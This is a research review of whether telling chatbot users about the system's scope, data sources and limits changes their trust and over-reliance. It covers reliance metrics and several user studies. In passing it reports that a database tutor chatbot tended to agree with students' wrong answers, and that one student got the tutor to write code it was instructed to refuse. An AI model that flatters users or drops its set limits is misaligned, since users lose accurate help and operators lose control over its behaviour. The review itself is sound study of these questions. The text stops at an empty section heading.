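# Telling users a chatbot's scope, data sources and limits: effects on trust and over-reliance

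## What disclosure is meant to change and how over-reliance is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer almost any question in fluent prose, and some of their answers are wrong. Organizations that offer chatbots therefore often tell users what the chatbot is for, where its information comes from and that it can make mistakes. Disclosure here means any statement of this kind. (Some researchers use the word for telling people that they are talking to a machine, which is a separate subject.)

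Researchers measure the effects of disclosure in different ways. Some ask users how much they trust the chatbot. Others count how often users accept its answers, but only some of these researchers account for whether the answers were right. Whether a message seems to work can therefore depend on the measure used.

Suppose a city's parking office runs a chatbot that opens with this message: "I answer questions about residents' parking permits. My answers come from the city's website as it stood in March. I can make mistakes, so check the fee before you pay." After reading it, someone with a speeding ticket should go elsewhere, someone asking about a rule that changed in June should doubt the answer, and everyone should look up the fee. Residents can do all this without thinking less of the chatbot overall. A resident who reads the message and then ignores a correct answer about Sunday parking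 is worse off than before.

### Trust and reliance

The usual definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), in which Lee and See described it as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. They argued that trust guides what people do with a machine, especially when the machine is too complex to understand completely.

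Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See used "over-trust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Trust can be calibrated to the system as a whole or to individual answers. A resident who correctly believes that a parking chatbot is right nine times in ten has calibrated trust in the system as a whole, but she still does not know which answers are wrong. Ideally, she would trust each answer according to how likely it is to be right.

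Reliance is the user's behavior in response to an answer. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define over-reliance more broadly, to include handing a system a task that the person should not have delegated.

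How much people trust advice often does not match how much they rely on it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on advice. For this reason, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

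People's trust ratings are related to how much they rely on an AI system, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting and relying on an AI system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so questionnaire scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. A disclosure could therefore lower trust ratings noticeably with little change in which answers people accept. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and similarly concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right answers.

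### From reading a message to correcting a mistake

For the parking message to lead a resident to pay the right fee, she has to complete five steps. Suppose the chatbot gives her last year's fee of $40 when the city now charges $60. She has to notice the message, suspect that this answer might be wrong, look up the fee, see that the two figures differ, and go with the city's. If four in five residents managed each step, only about a third would complete all five.

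*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle false chatbot answers, splits this chain into three parts. Skepticism means recognizing that an answer may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification means checking it against another source. The review distinguishes attempted from successful verification, because a person can check and still miss the error. For example, the resident might open the city's price list and read the line for the wrong zone. Reliance is whether the answer affects the person's decision.

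People do not always go through these parts in order. A user may suspect an answer and follow it anyway, or reject it without finding anything wrong.

According to the review, users may become skeptical because something in the answer looks odd, such as an inconsistency or a conflict with what they already know. They may also know that certain kinds of content, such as numbers, policy provisions or citations, are wrong more often. A specific warning such as "Check the fee" draws on this second kind of knowledge. General warnings such as "I can make mistakes" don't indicate which answer to suspect, and they had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed.

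Most experiments measure only the final outcome, reliance. All 18 studies in the reviewers' table examine it, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. So when a warning fails to change what users accept, the experiment usually cannot show why. Users may not have read the warning, or they may have read it but had no practical way to check the answers. A designer would need to know which, because larger print might solve the first problem and a link to the price list might solve the second.

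### The measures

If a researcher knows which answers were right, two fractions describe a user's reliance:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ right answers shown

Over-reliance and under-reliance need to be measured together, since a user can bring over-reliance down to zero by rejecting all of the chatbot's advice. Yet of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

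When the answer is a number, "accept" and "reject" are too crude, because people often settle somewhere in between. Researchers then ask for an estimate before and after the advice and calculate:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Someone who first guesses 40, receives the advice 100 and settles on 60 has moved 20 of the 60 points toward the advice, so their weight of advice is one third. Zero means ignoring the advice and one means adopting it completely. The measure is undefined if the advice equals the first guess. It shows how far people moved, but judging whether they moved too far or not far enough also requires knowing whether the advice was right.

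The two simple fractions also have a weakness. If a user would have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot, the over-reliance fraction still counts the case, although the chatbot only confirmed a mistake the user had already made. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by having participants answer first, see the advice, and then answer again. They keep only the cases in which exactly one of the two, the participant's first answer or the advice, was right:

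relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to score this high in practice, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could detect.

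Calculating these ratios requires a first answer from participants. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions do not include one, and that people may cling to a first answer once they have given it. This objection seems particularly relevant to chatbots, since people often ask a chatbot because they do not have an answer.

The same label can also refer to different measures. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft summary of about 50 papers, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu attribute to Schemmer and colleagues a measure of agreement with all correct outputs, including those that match the user's initial answer. Schemmer and colleagues' original ratio excludes those cases. Two experiments can therefore report different levels of "AI reliance" for users who behaved identically.

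All of these measures assume that an answer is either right or wrong, but a chatbot's answer may contain four correct sentences and one false one. Both Ibrahim and colleagues and Passi and colleagues name this as a difficulty. A more basic objection to judging users by outcomes is that a sensible decision can still lead to a wrong answer. Passi and colleagues quote an example in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the system is sensible, but an outcome-based measure would record over-reliance on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. The alternative is to judge whether the user had good reason to expect a right answer. This requires the researcher to know how reliable the system is on that kind of question and what the user could have known about its reliability.

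### Why a drop in over-reliance can be bad news

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. With only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong one is left with the right one. The user's score is therefore the number of right answers accepted plus the number of wrong answers rejected. Schoeffer and colleagues set out this relationship formally. The table compares one user under three hypothetical conditions.

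| Condition | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 76 | 18 | 5% | 90% | 78 |
| Warning that makes the user more cautious | 60 | 14 | 25% | 70% | 66 |
| Message that helps the user tell answers apart | 76 | 6 | 5% | 30% | 90 |

The warning cuts over-reliance from 90% to 70%, but the user's score falls by 12 because they catch only 4 more wrong answers and reject 16 more right ones. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would call the warning a success.

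Without a message, the user accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, a gap of five points. After the warning, the user accepts 75% and 70%. The gap is the same, so the user has become more reluctant to accept any answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the last row, the gap is 65 points.

Someone who accepts every answer scores 80, the same as the chatbot working alone. The user with no message scores slightly lower, and the warned user much lower. Only the user who can tell right answers from wrong ones scores higher than the chatbot alone, a result Schoeffer and colleagues call complementarity.

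The choice of test questions can hide all of this. The warning would appear to triple the user's score, from 2 to 6, if an experiment showed only the 20 wrong answers, and would appear only harmful if it showed only right ones.

General caution is sometimes useful. The warning lowered acceptance by 20 percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, which would have raised the score if the chatbot had been wrong on more than half of the questions. Some errors also do more harm than others. With the numbers in the table, the warning is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much damage as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for questions about drug doses, but it is less likely for questions about Sunday parking.

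The ratios from Schemmer and colleagues separate the errors the chatbot caused from those the user had already made. Suppose the user with no message had first answered alone and been right on 12 of the 20 questions that the chatbot got wrong. Of the 18 wrong answers the user then accepted, 8 confirmed the user's own mistakes and 10 replaced right answers. The user kept 2 of the 12 right answers, so relative self-reliance is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%.

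### How large over-reliance is in recent experiments

Two sets of experiments from 2026 show how much over-reliance there can be for a disclosure to reduce. Neither tested a disclosure.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they wished. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less here because the researchers controlled which answers were wrong.

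In the first study, run in a laboratory with 359 participants, people with access to the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with access were also more confident, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for those without it.

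The 79.8% excludes everyone who never opened the chat. Across all the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, participants followed a wrong answer on roughly 42%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a comparison with another experiment has to use the same measure for both experiments.

Across all the studies, participants who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. This last outcome is a normal risk with open questions but is impossible with the yes-or-no questions in the table above. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender." People who trusted AI more were more prone to it, so trust matters, even though measuring it is a poor substitute for observing behavior.

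One manipulation in the third study made participants better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is what a good disclosure should do. Some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones (92.2% against 87.6%). A chatbot's opening message offers neither payment nor feedback, so this result shows that people can improve but doesn't show that a message alone will make them improve.

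Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people decline to answer, which the usual measures miss. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They could always say that they did not know. The advice came from the model Step 3.5 Flash and was almost always wrong.

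In one experiment, people without AI advice declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask for it. Across the unpaid conditions, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the unpaid groups. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people normally move only about a third of the way toward another person's advice, so this degree of deference is unusual. Paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones helped somewhat. In the experiment that displayed the advice automatically, correct answers among people with AI rose from 7% to 14%, still well below the 27% among people without it.

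These experiments are a limited baseline. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model would get wrong, so their results do not measure under-reliance or show how people would treat a chatbot that is usually right. They also did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere. Neither set of experiments shows how often people are wrong in ordinary use, which depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Better chatbots will not necessarily make users more careful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people tended to over-rely on highly capable AI agents and under-rely on weaker ones.

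### Kinds of disclosure

The parking chatbot's message combined several statements that could each appear alone. The main kinds of disclosure are:

- Scope statements, which describe what the chatbot is meant to do and what it will not do.
- Data-source statements, which describe the chatbot's information as a whole, such as its training data or the documents it draws on.
- General warnings, which are fixed messages that the chatbot can make mistakes, the same whatever the answer.
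- Persistent disclaimers, which are cautions that appear with every answer, and confidence signals, which vary with how likely a particular answer is to be right.
- Citations, which are references or links attached to a particular answer.
- Descriptions of known failures, which tell users on what kinds of question the system goes wrong, or how often.

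## Stating what the chatbot is for and what it will not do

A scope statement could change what people ask a chatbot and how they treat its answers. There is more reason to expect the first effect. A resident who reads that the parking chatbot handles only permits has a reason to take her speeding ticket elsewhere, but she hasn't learned whether its answers about permits are right.

General-purpose chatbots give users few hints about their limits. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the versatility of these systems can foster an "illusion of universal competence," which hides the subjects they handle badly. Google PAIR's *Set the right expectations*, a guide for designers of AI products, recommends being open about both capabilities and limitations, on the grounds that users will then over-trust the product less, be less disappointed when it fails and perhaps use it more in the long run. Experiments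 have given this argument mixed support, and only one comes close to testing an ordinary scope statement on a chatbot.

### A tutor for a database course

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of scope statement with a chatbot tutor that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The test took place in spring 2024, during an assignment in an upper-year database course at a Canadian university. Of the 199 students who completed the assignment, 188 talked to the tutor.

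The assignment earned bonus marks and had four questions about locking protocols, the rules that keep simultaneous users of a database from corrupting each other's work. Most of the analysis concerns the first question. Students could select any of five options, first on their own and then again with the tutor's help, so the researchers could see how their answers changed.

Before using the tutor, each student read one of three texts, which the researchers assigned at random:

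- The full system prompt, meaning the instructions that the researchers had given GPT-4. It described how the tutor should guide students, gave details of the class and the assignment, and restricted the topics of conversation.
- A short summary of the same instructions. Under "Goals," students read that the tutor could help them with hints, clarifications and learning strategies. Under "Restrictions," they read that it would not provide code or direct solutions, or discuss unrelated topics.
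- A filler text about an educational concept, so that the control group also had something to read.

Students had to stay on the page for at least 20 seconds. Few live services could require this, so these students probably read the statements more carefully than ordinary users would.

For some students, the researchers also instructed GPT-4 to end each of the tutor's replies by mentioning its limitations and asking students to be careful about accuracy. GPT-4 wrote this caution itself, so the wording varied from reply to reply. The three texts, each with or without the caution, made six groups of roughly 33 students.

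### What the scope statements changed

The tutor gave poor guidance on the first question, which the researchers had not intended. Students often asked it whether a particular option was correct, and Bo and colleagues suspect that it tended to agree with them. After students consulted it, their scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, but their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a 7-point scale. At the start of the experiment, they had rated their trust in the accuracy of chatbots at only 3.15 out of 7.

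Neither scope statement reduced the loss of marks. Students changed an average of 1.16 selections, and this average did not differ among the three reading groups.

The result is less surprising given what the students had read. The restrictions described what the tutor would refuse to do, but not what it was likely to get wrong. The tutor was meant for questions about locking protocols, so a student who took the statement seriously had no reason to doubt the answer. A scope statement would be more likely to prevent errors if it identified questions outside the chatbot's competence. Researchers could then count how many people took those questions elsewhere. The classroom experiment did not include such questions.

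Students who read the full system prompt gained less confidence than the control group, but their marks were no better. This made them better calibrated, since they were somewhat less sure of answers that the tutor had often made worse.

The full prompt also affected how students began the conversation. Bo and colleagues sorted each student's first message by whether it copied the assignment question, paraphrased it, asked about a broader concept or did something else. Students who had read the full prompt were more likely to paraphrase the question and less likely to copy it. One said they would supply a locking protocol and an assumption, then ask a question about them. The researchers do not know why the full prompt had these effects. It may have given students an example of detailed instructions to a chatbot, which would make it as much a lesson in prompting as a scope statement.

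Students who read either scope statement also asked fewer conceptual questions about the course, perhaps because they thought the tutor would discuss only the unit in the assignment. Scope statements can therefore discourage some suitable questions as well as unsuitable ones.

### Raised and disappointed expectations

Bo and colleagues also asked students how helpful they expected the tutor to be, before and after they read their assigned text. Expected helpfulness rose by 0.36 points on a 7-point scale among students who read a scope statement and by 0.03 among those who read the filler. After students used the tutor, the ratings fell by 1.28 points in the scope-statement groups and by 0.83 in the control group. The long prompt and the short summary did not differ significantly in their effect on expectations.

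If the later fall is counted from the rating after reading, the scope-statement groups ended about 0.92 points below their starting point and the control group about 0.80 below. The statements seem to have temporarily raised students' expectations and then led to greater disappointment, with little difference in their final opinion.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from Google PAIR's guide. The short summary may explain why, since it listed what the tutor was meant to do but not how well it did it. A reader could easily take "hints" and "clarifications" as a promise of good hints and correct clarifications. One student had expected help approaching the question and complained that the tutor kept repeating definitions instead.

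Thirty-three students also compared the tutor with ChatGPT, and most of them preferred ChatGPT even though the tutor ran on GPT-4. A tutor that deliberately withholds complete solutions may look less capable to students who are used to getting them. Bo and colleagues suggest explaining a specialized chatbot's scope by comparing it with ChatGPT, since many users will make the comparison anyway, but they did not test this.

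### The caution in the tutor's replies

Students who saw the caution lost 0.05 marks on average, and those who did not lost 0.14. If the caution had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 6% of the time (p = 0.06), and researchers usually require less than 5%. Students who saw the caution also made slightly fewer changes to their answers (1.04 against 1.26), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

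Bo and colleagues write in the abstract that such messages "may effectively mitigate learners' overreliance" when the advice is wrong. In the discussion, they drop the "may," state that the cautions improved performance, and recommend them to designers as a low-effort measure. The figures suggest only that the caution might have helped and that a larger experiment would be worthwhile.

The clearest difference was in the length of students' messages, which averaged 26 words with the caution and 22 without it (p = 0.03). The researchers think the caution may have led students to explain themselves more fully. But they report eight p-values and mention no adjustment for testing multiple outcomes. If the caution had no effect on any outcome and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about one in three.

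Marks are also an indirect measure of over-reliance. The tutor was live, so different students received different advice, and the researchers did not report how often students accepted the advice when it was wrong and when it was right. Because the advice on this question was often poor, students could have kept more marks simply by being slower to change anything, and with a more accurate tutor the same reluctance might have cost them marks. (Jessica Bo and other colleagues tested a persistent disclaimer again in 2025, on different tasks.)

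### What students wanted to know

When Bo and colleagues asked for comments, 45.7% of students expressed disappointment with the tutor and 41.7% were positive. Many complaints were about wrong or inconsistent answers. Some students said they had enough information about the tutor, and one found the full system prompt almost too much. Students who wanted more information mostly asked about the tutor's accuracy, the course materials it knew, its training data and its confidence in each answer, rather than its goals. Many also wanted examples of good prompts.

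In *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026), young people discussing mental health chatbots similarly recommended an introduction that explains the chatbot's functions, data practices and reasoning. They hoped this would let them judge the chatbot's accuracy for themselves. These are preferences, however, and the database students show that people can read an introduction and still follow bad advice.

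A statement of purpose may also change what people mean when they say they trust a chatbot. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes children who judged a chatbot by whether it did what it was supposed to do. By this standard, even a chatbot designed to give wrong answers could be trustworthy if it gave them reliably. A high trust rating after a scope statement might therefore mean that users think the chatbot matches its description, not that they expect its answers to be true.

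For many of the database students, the instructor's approval mattered more than any description. One said they would not trust the tutor's output unless the professor guaranteed it. Another thought the tutor was only "ok" but would use it, mainly because the instructor had approved it. A third wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would count against the tutor and not the student. Bo and colleagues worry that people who think this way will leave it to someone else to check the output. The survey may have encouraged these comments, because its questions about trust, helpfulness and future use all referred to a chatbot "approved by my course instructor."

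The government's name could also act as an endorsement of official services such as GOV.UK Chat. But official authority does not always make people less careful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) reports a study in which 61 community health workers in rural India saw four chatbot interfaces with identical health content. The workers liked the version written in the health department's formal voice least, but it reduced over-reliance and prompted them to pause and cross-check. They preferred a version built around stories from fellow health workers, and often trusted its advice even when it was wrong. The students were responding to an instructor's endorsement rather than a bureaucratic tone, which may explain part of the contrast.

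Stating the tutor's restrictions also tempted some students to test them. One who had read the full system prompt reported taking the tutor completely off topic and getting it to write code, both of which it was supposed to refuse. Bo and colleagues treat this as an undesirable side effect of transparency. It also shows that the scope statement was inaccurate, because the summary said the tutor "will not" provide code when the researchers had only instructed it not to. Designers should test whether a chatbot refuses a request before telling users that it will.

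### Satisfaction without better decisions

Several years before ChatGPT appeared, *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) used an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests to test the idea of preparing users for an imperfect system. The researchers set the assistant's accuracy at 50%, well below the 75% that people expected in pretests.

All participants first read a short description of what the assistant did, which amounts to a scope statement. Some participants also saw a gauge showing that the assistant was 50% accurate, example sentences with the assistant's decisions, a slider for choosing between missed requests and false alarms, or a combination of these. In the first experiment, the gauge lowered expected accuracy by about 11 percentage points, although participants still expected accuracy above 50%.

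In the second experiment, participants handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. One missed eight meeting requests and raised two false alarms, and the other missed two and raised eight. An acceptance rating combined questions such as whether participants found the assistant helpful and would use it again. With the version that missed more requests, the rating was 5.23 out of 7 among people who had seen one of the three additions and 4.56 among those who had seen none. With the other version, the additions made no significant difference.

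Kocielnik and colleagues argue that the second version had already met people's expectations, so there was no disappointment to reduce. Both versions were equally accurate, but users could easily ignore a false alarm, while a missed request meant they had to read more carefully and enter the meeting by hand.

The additions made users more tolerant of the assistant's mistakes, but did not make them significantly more accurate or faster at handling the emails. It is uncertain whether words alone increased tolerance. When the researchers looked at each addition separately, only the slider had a clearly significant effect, while the effect of the accuracy gauge fell short of the usual threshold.

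The contrast with the database tutor suggests that the content of the statement matters. The email users learned an unflattering truth about the assistant's performance and were less disappointed by its worse version, while the students learned what the tutor was meant to do and were more disappointed. This explanation is only plausible, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

A chatbot can explain what it can do when a problem arises, instead of describing its scope at the start. Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Transparent Conversational Agents* with a voice agent that recommended recipes. They recruited 56 people and analyzed data from 52, each of whom used the agent three times. One version of the agent asked people to repeat themselves when it did not understand them. The other described its capabilities at those moments, and also pointed out shortcuts.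 For example, it told people who had named three ingredients one at a time that they could name several at once.

People who used the second version spoke in longer sentences, averaging 5.6 words instead of 4.8, but they were not significantly better at identifying what the agent could do. The researchers asked about six capabilities, two of which did not exist, and scored the answers from −6 (all wrong) to 6 (all right). After the third conversation, the average score was 3.73 for the agent that explained itself and 3.69 for the basic one. Both groups had improved with practice. Ratings of the conversation did not differ significantly. The researchers did not study whether people accepted wrong information.

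Using the agent was a less reliable way to learn what it could not do. For the missing capabilities, the most common response was "I do not know." One participant asked the agent to read a recipe aloud without success, but thought it might have misheard the request. A failed attempt does not always reveal a limit, which is an argument for stating limits explicitly. The statement also has to be clear. The agent sometimes repeated a request for a winter recipe in its reply even though it could not search by season, so people could think it had.

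### Recent experiments

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 test scope statements directly. None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table does, and the reviewers add that the effect of an organization's branding on users' judgment is understudied. Two other recent experiments come close to testing scope statements directly.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The tools video explained which tasks the models are suited to, so it resembles a scope statement for language models in general. In the first study (470 participants), people who watched the tools video were more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted than people who watched no video (5.39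 against 4.70 out of 7). They also trusted the models' output more than people who watched the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31).

The second study measured reliance by giving 604 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a prewritten response from a fictitious chatbot. Half of the responses were wrong. People who had watched the tools video agreed with the chatbot 74.4% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who had watched no video, which is not a significant difference. A message about what language models are good for had made people in the first study feel more capable, but it did not measurably change how often people in the second study followed the chatbot's answers.

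The machines video explained how the models produce text. Its one effect on reliance was that people who watched it agreed with fewer self-contradictory responses (57%, compared with 62% across all groups). Chen and colleagues had arranged for half of these responses to reach the right answer, so rejecting more of them did not necessarily mean catching more errors.

Explaining how a system works can backfire. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an assistant based on GPT-3.5. Half watched a four-minute video on what the assistant did and how to use it. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it generated suggestions. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

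People who watched the longer video, which explained the assistant more fully, accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. They also found the assistant easier to use. Rismani and colleagues had expected the fuller explanation to make people more careful. They suggest that feeling well informed about the assistant may have led people to trust it too much.

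The experiment was small, and 67% of those who watched the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who watched the long one. Additional tests did not show that this difference explained the result. In a pilot with eight people, by contrast, those who received the fuller explanation had fewer faulty suggestions among those they accepted. Everyone in the main experiment watched one of the two videos, so the results cannot show whether describing the assistant's purpose was better than giving no description.

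## Stating where the chatbot's information comes from

The parking chatbot's opening message included the sentence "My answers come from the city's website as it stood in March." A data-source statement like this can give users a reason to trust every answer more if it describes the data as official or expert, or less if it describes the data as of doubtful quality. Researchers have tested both kinds of statement, but mostly by collecting ratings, so there is much less evidence on whether users catch mistakes.

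### Telling people that the data may be poor

In October 2023, researchers in Germany asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about buying sunscreen with nanoparticles. Participants then read a conversation on the subject between a user and a chatbot called ChatAI, but did not use a live chatbot themselves. About half first saw a notice that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality.

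Before the study, the researchers registered their predictions that the notice would lower ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, its trustworthiness and the credibility of its information. They also decided in advance that the smallest effect that would matter was a Cohen's f of 0.15. For two groups of equal size, this means that the averages are 0.3 standard deviations apart.

All three effects were below the researchers' minimum effect size. Cohen's f was 0.07 for trustworthiness and 0.06 for credibility, neither statistically significant, and 0.10 for objectivity, which was significant. The researchers conclude that the notice did not affect these perceptions "at all." This slightly overstates the result, since there was some evidence of a small drop in perceived objectivity.

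The questionnaire could detect a difference. In February 2024, the same researchers gave 1,059 other people equivalent information about sunscreen, attributed either to ChatAI or to a human scientist. The scientist scored 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and ChatAI 5.11, an effect size of 0.31. People's existing attitudes toward chatbots in general mattered more, with an effect size of 0.55 in the first experiment.

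One possible explanation is that people overlooked the notice. Fifty-five percent of participants failed a question about whether they had received information on ChatAI's data sources. The results were similar among the roughly 230 people who passed, but that was too few to detect a small effect reliably. The researchers also suggest that the notice was too general, or that the advice agreed with what people already believed and gave them no reason to think about its source.

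Everything ChatAI told the user about nanoparticles was correct, so if the notice had worked as predicted, it would have made people doubt good information. The experiment tested whether a statement about data affects trust, but not whether it helps people catch errors. The result also dates from less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when many participants had little experience with chatbots.

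### Showing people that the data are good

The opposite message has had larger effects, but in experiments with image classifiers instead of chatbots. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a mock-up of a system that recognized emotions in photographs of faces. Participants read that the system had learned from nearly 10,000 images labeled by volunteers, and then saw a sample of them. About half of the participants saw only correct labels, while the rest saw a sample in which half of the labels were wrong, with some happy faces labeled "sad."

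One group of participants then saw the system classify two Black and two White faces correctly. A second group saw it classify both White faces correctly and both Black faces incorrectly. A third group saw no results.

Chen and Sundar measured three kinds of trust with a questionnaire:

- Cognitive trust, the belief that the system is competent and reliable.
- Affective trust, an emotional bond with the system.
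- Behavioral trust, a willingness to act on the system's judgments. Participants only reported this willingness, so it is not a measure of reliance.

Accurate labels made people see the training data as more credible, and people who saw the data as credible trusted the system more. For cognitive trust, this difference disappeared among people who had seen the system produce biased results. Among people who had seen no results, estimated cognitive trust was 5.62 out of 7 for those who found the data highly credible and 3.37 for those who did not. Among people who had seen biased results, the figures were 3.66 and 3.53.

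The other two kinds of trust were more persistent. Even after the biased results, people who had seen accurate labels felt a stronger bond with the system and were more willing to follow it than people who had seen inaccurate ones. The estimated advantage in behavioral trust was 1.4 to 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 to 3.0 points among people who had seen no results. Chen and Sundar worry that this could lead to automation bias, a tendency to over-trust a machine even when it makes obvious errors.

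However, the advantage was over a low baseline. Behavioral trust averaged 3.06 out of 7 across the experiment, so few people were eager to follow the system. Participants also saw just two mistakes and may have dismissed them as a one-time problem.

*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (Chen and Sundar, 2024) reports a second experiment, with 597 people, that tested signs of racial diversity instead of accurate labels. When the interface showed diversity in the training data or among the people who had labeled it, participants expected the system to be fairer and trusted it more. Chen and Sundar attribute this to a mental shortcut in which people assume that a system with representative data must be fair. That is a reasonable first guess, but a system trained on diverse data can still treat groups differently.

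People are also poor at spotting some problems in training data. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) describes three experiments, with 769 participants in total, that used a similar emotion classifier. Some participants saw training data in which the happy faces were mostly White and the sad faces mostly Black. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants noticed nothing wrong and generally began to suspect bias only when the system's results were biased.

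In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, participants easily recognized bad labels. They rated labeling accuracy at 6.10 out of 7 when it was perfect and 1.77 when half the labels were wrong. A happy face labeled "sad" is an obvious mistake in a single picture, but people notice a skewed sample only by comparing many pictures and thinking about what is missing. The problems chatbot users would have to detect seem closer to a skewed sample. Users cannot look through the text a language model learned from, and a small sample of it would reveal little about what it lacks.

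### A chatbot with medical training data

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) ran the closest test of a "good data" claim for a chatbot in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. In July 2025, they showed 1,502 American adults scripted conversations in which a patient asked for advice on cholesterol, chest discomfort and freezing her eggs. They told participants that the advice came from one of three sources: a licensed human nurse, ChatGPT (described as not built for clinical use), or an "AI nurse" (described as custom-trained on medical data to simulate a health professional).

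The special training made no detectable difference. For the cholesterol and chest-pain conversations, participants rated the credibility of the AI nurse's advice at 3.13 out of 5, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the human nurse's at 3.53. They were also about as likely to think the patient should follow the AI nurse's advice as ChatGPT's. Inattention is a less likely explanation here than in the ChatAI experiment, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not identify the source of the advice. People may still have remembered the name "AI nurse" but forgotten how it was trained.

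Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have benefited from its familiarity, or that people already consider it competent in most subjects. Each participant saw only one source, so none compared the two systems directly. Because the AI nurse's description combined a data-source statement with a scope statement, even a positive result could not have been attributed to the data-source statement alone.

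The claim may have mattered more to people who were skeptical of conventional medicine. Participants who were more skeptical rated the AI nurse as more competent, although the correlation was weak (0.18), and there was no such relationship for ChatGPT. A system with medical knowledge but no connection to doctors may appeal to people who distrust doctors.

How plausible the advice sounded affected its credibility about as much as its source did. Advice that matched common expectations scored 3.46 for credibility and counterintuitive advice scored 3.12, although both were accurate. If people judge advice by its plausibility, they may accept a wrong answer that sounds sensible, whatever they know about the chatbot's data. The experiment could not test this because it did not include medical advice that was plausible but wrong.

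Neither the notice about ChatAI's unknown sources nor the AI nurse's medical training had much effect on ratings. Yet one participant in *AI Ethics and Social Norms* (2025) suggested that users would trust chatbots significantly more if the chatbots were more open about their data and the sources behind their responses. People may want information about data without giving it much weight when they judge a particular piece of advice.

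### Questions that the data cannot answer

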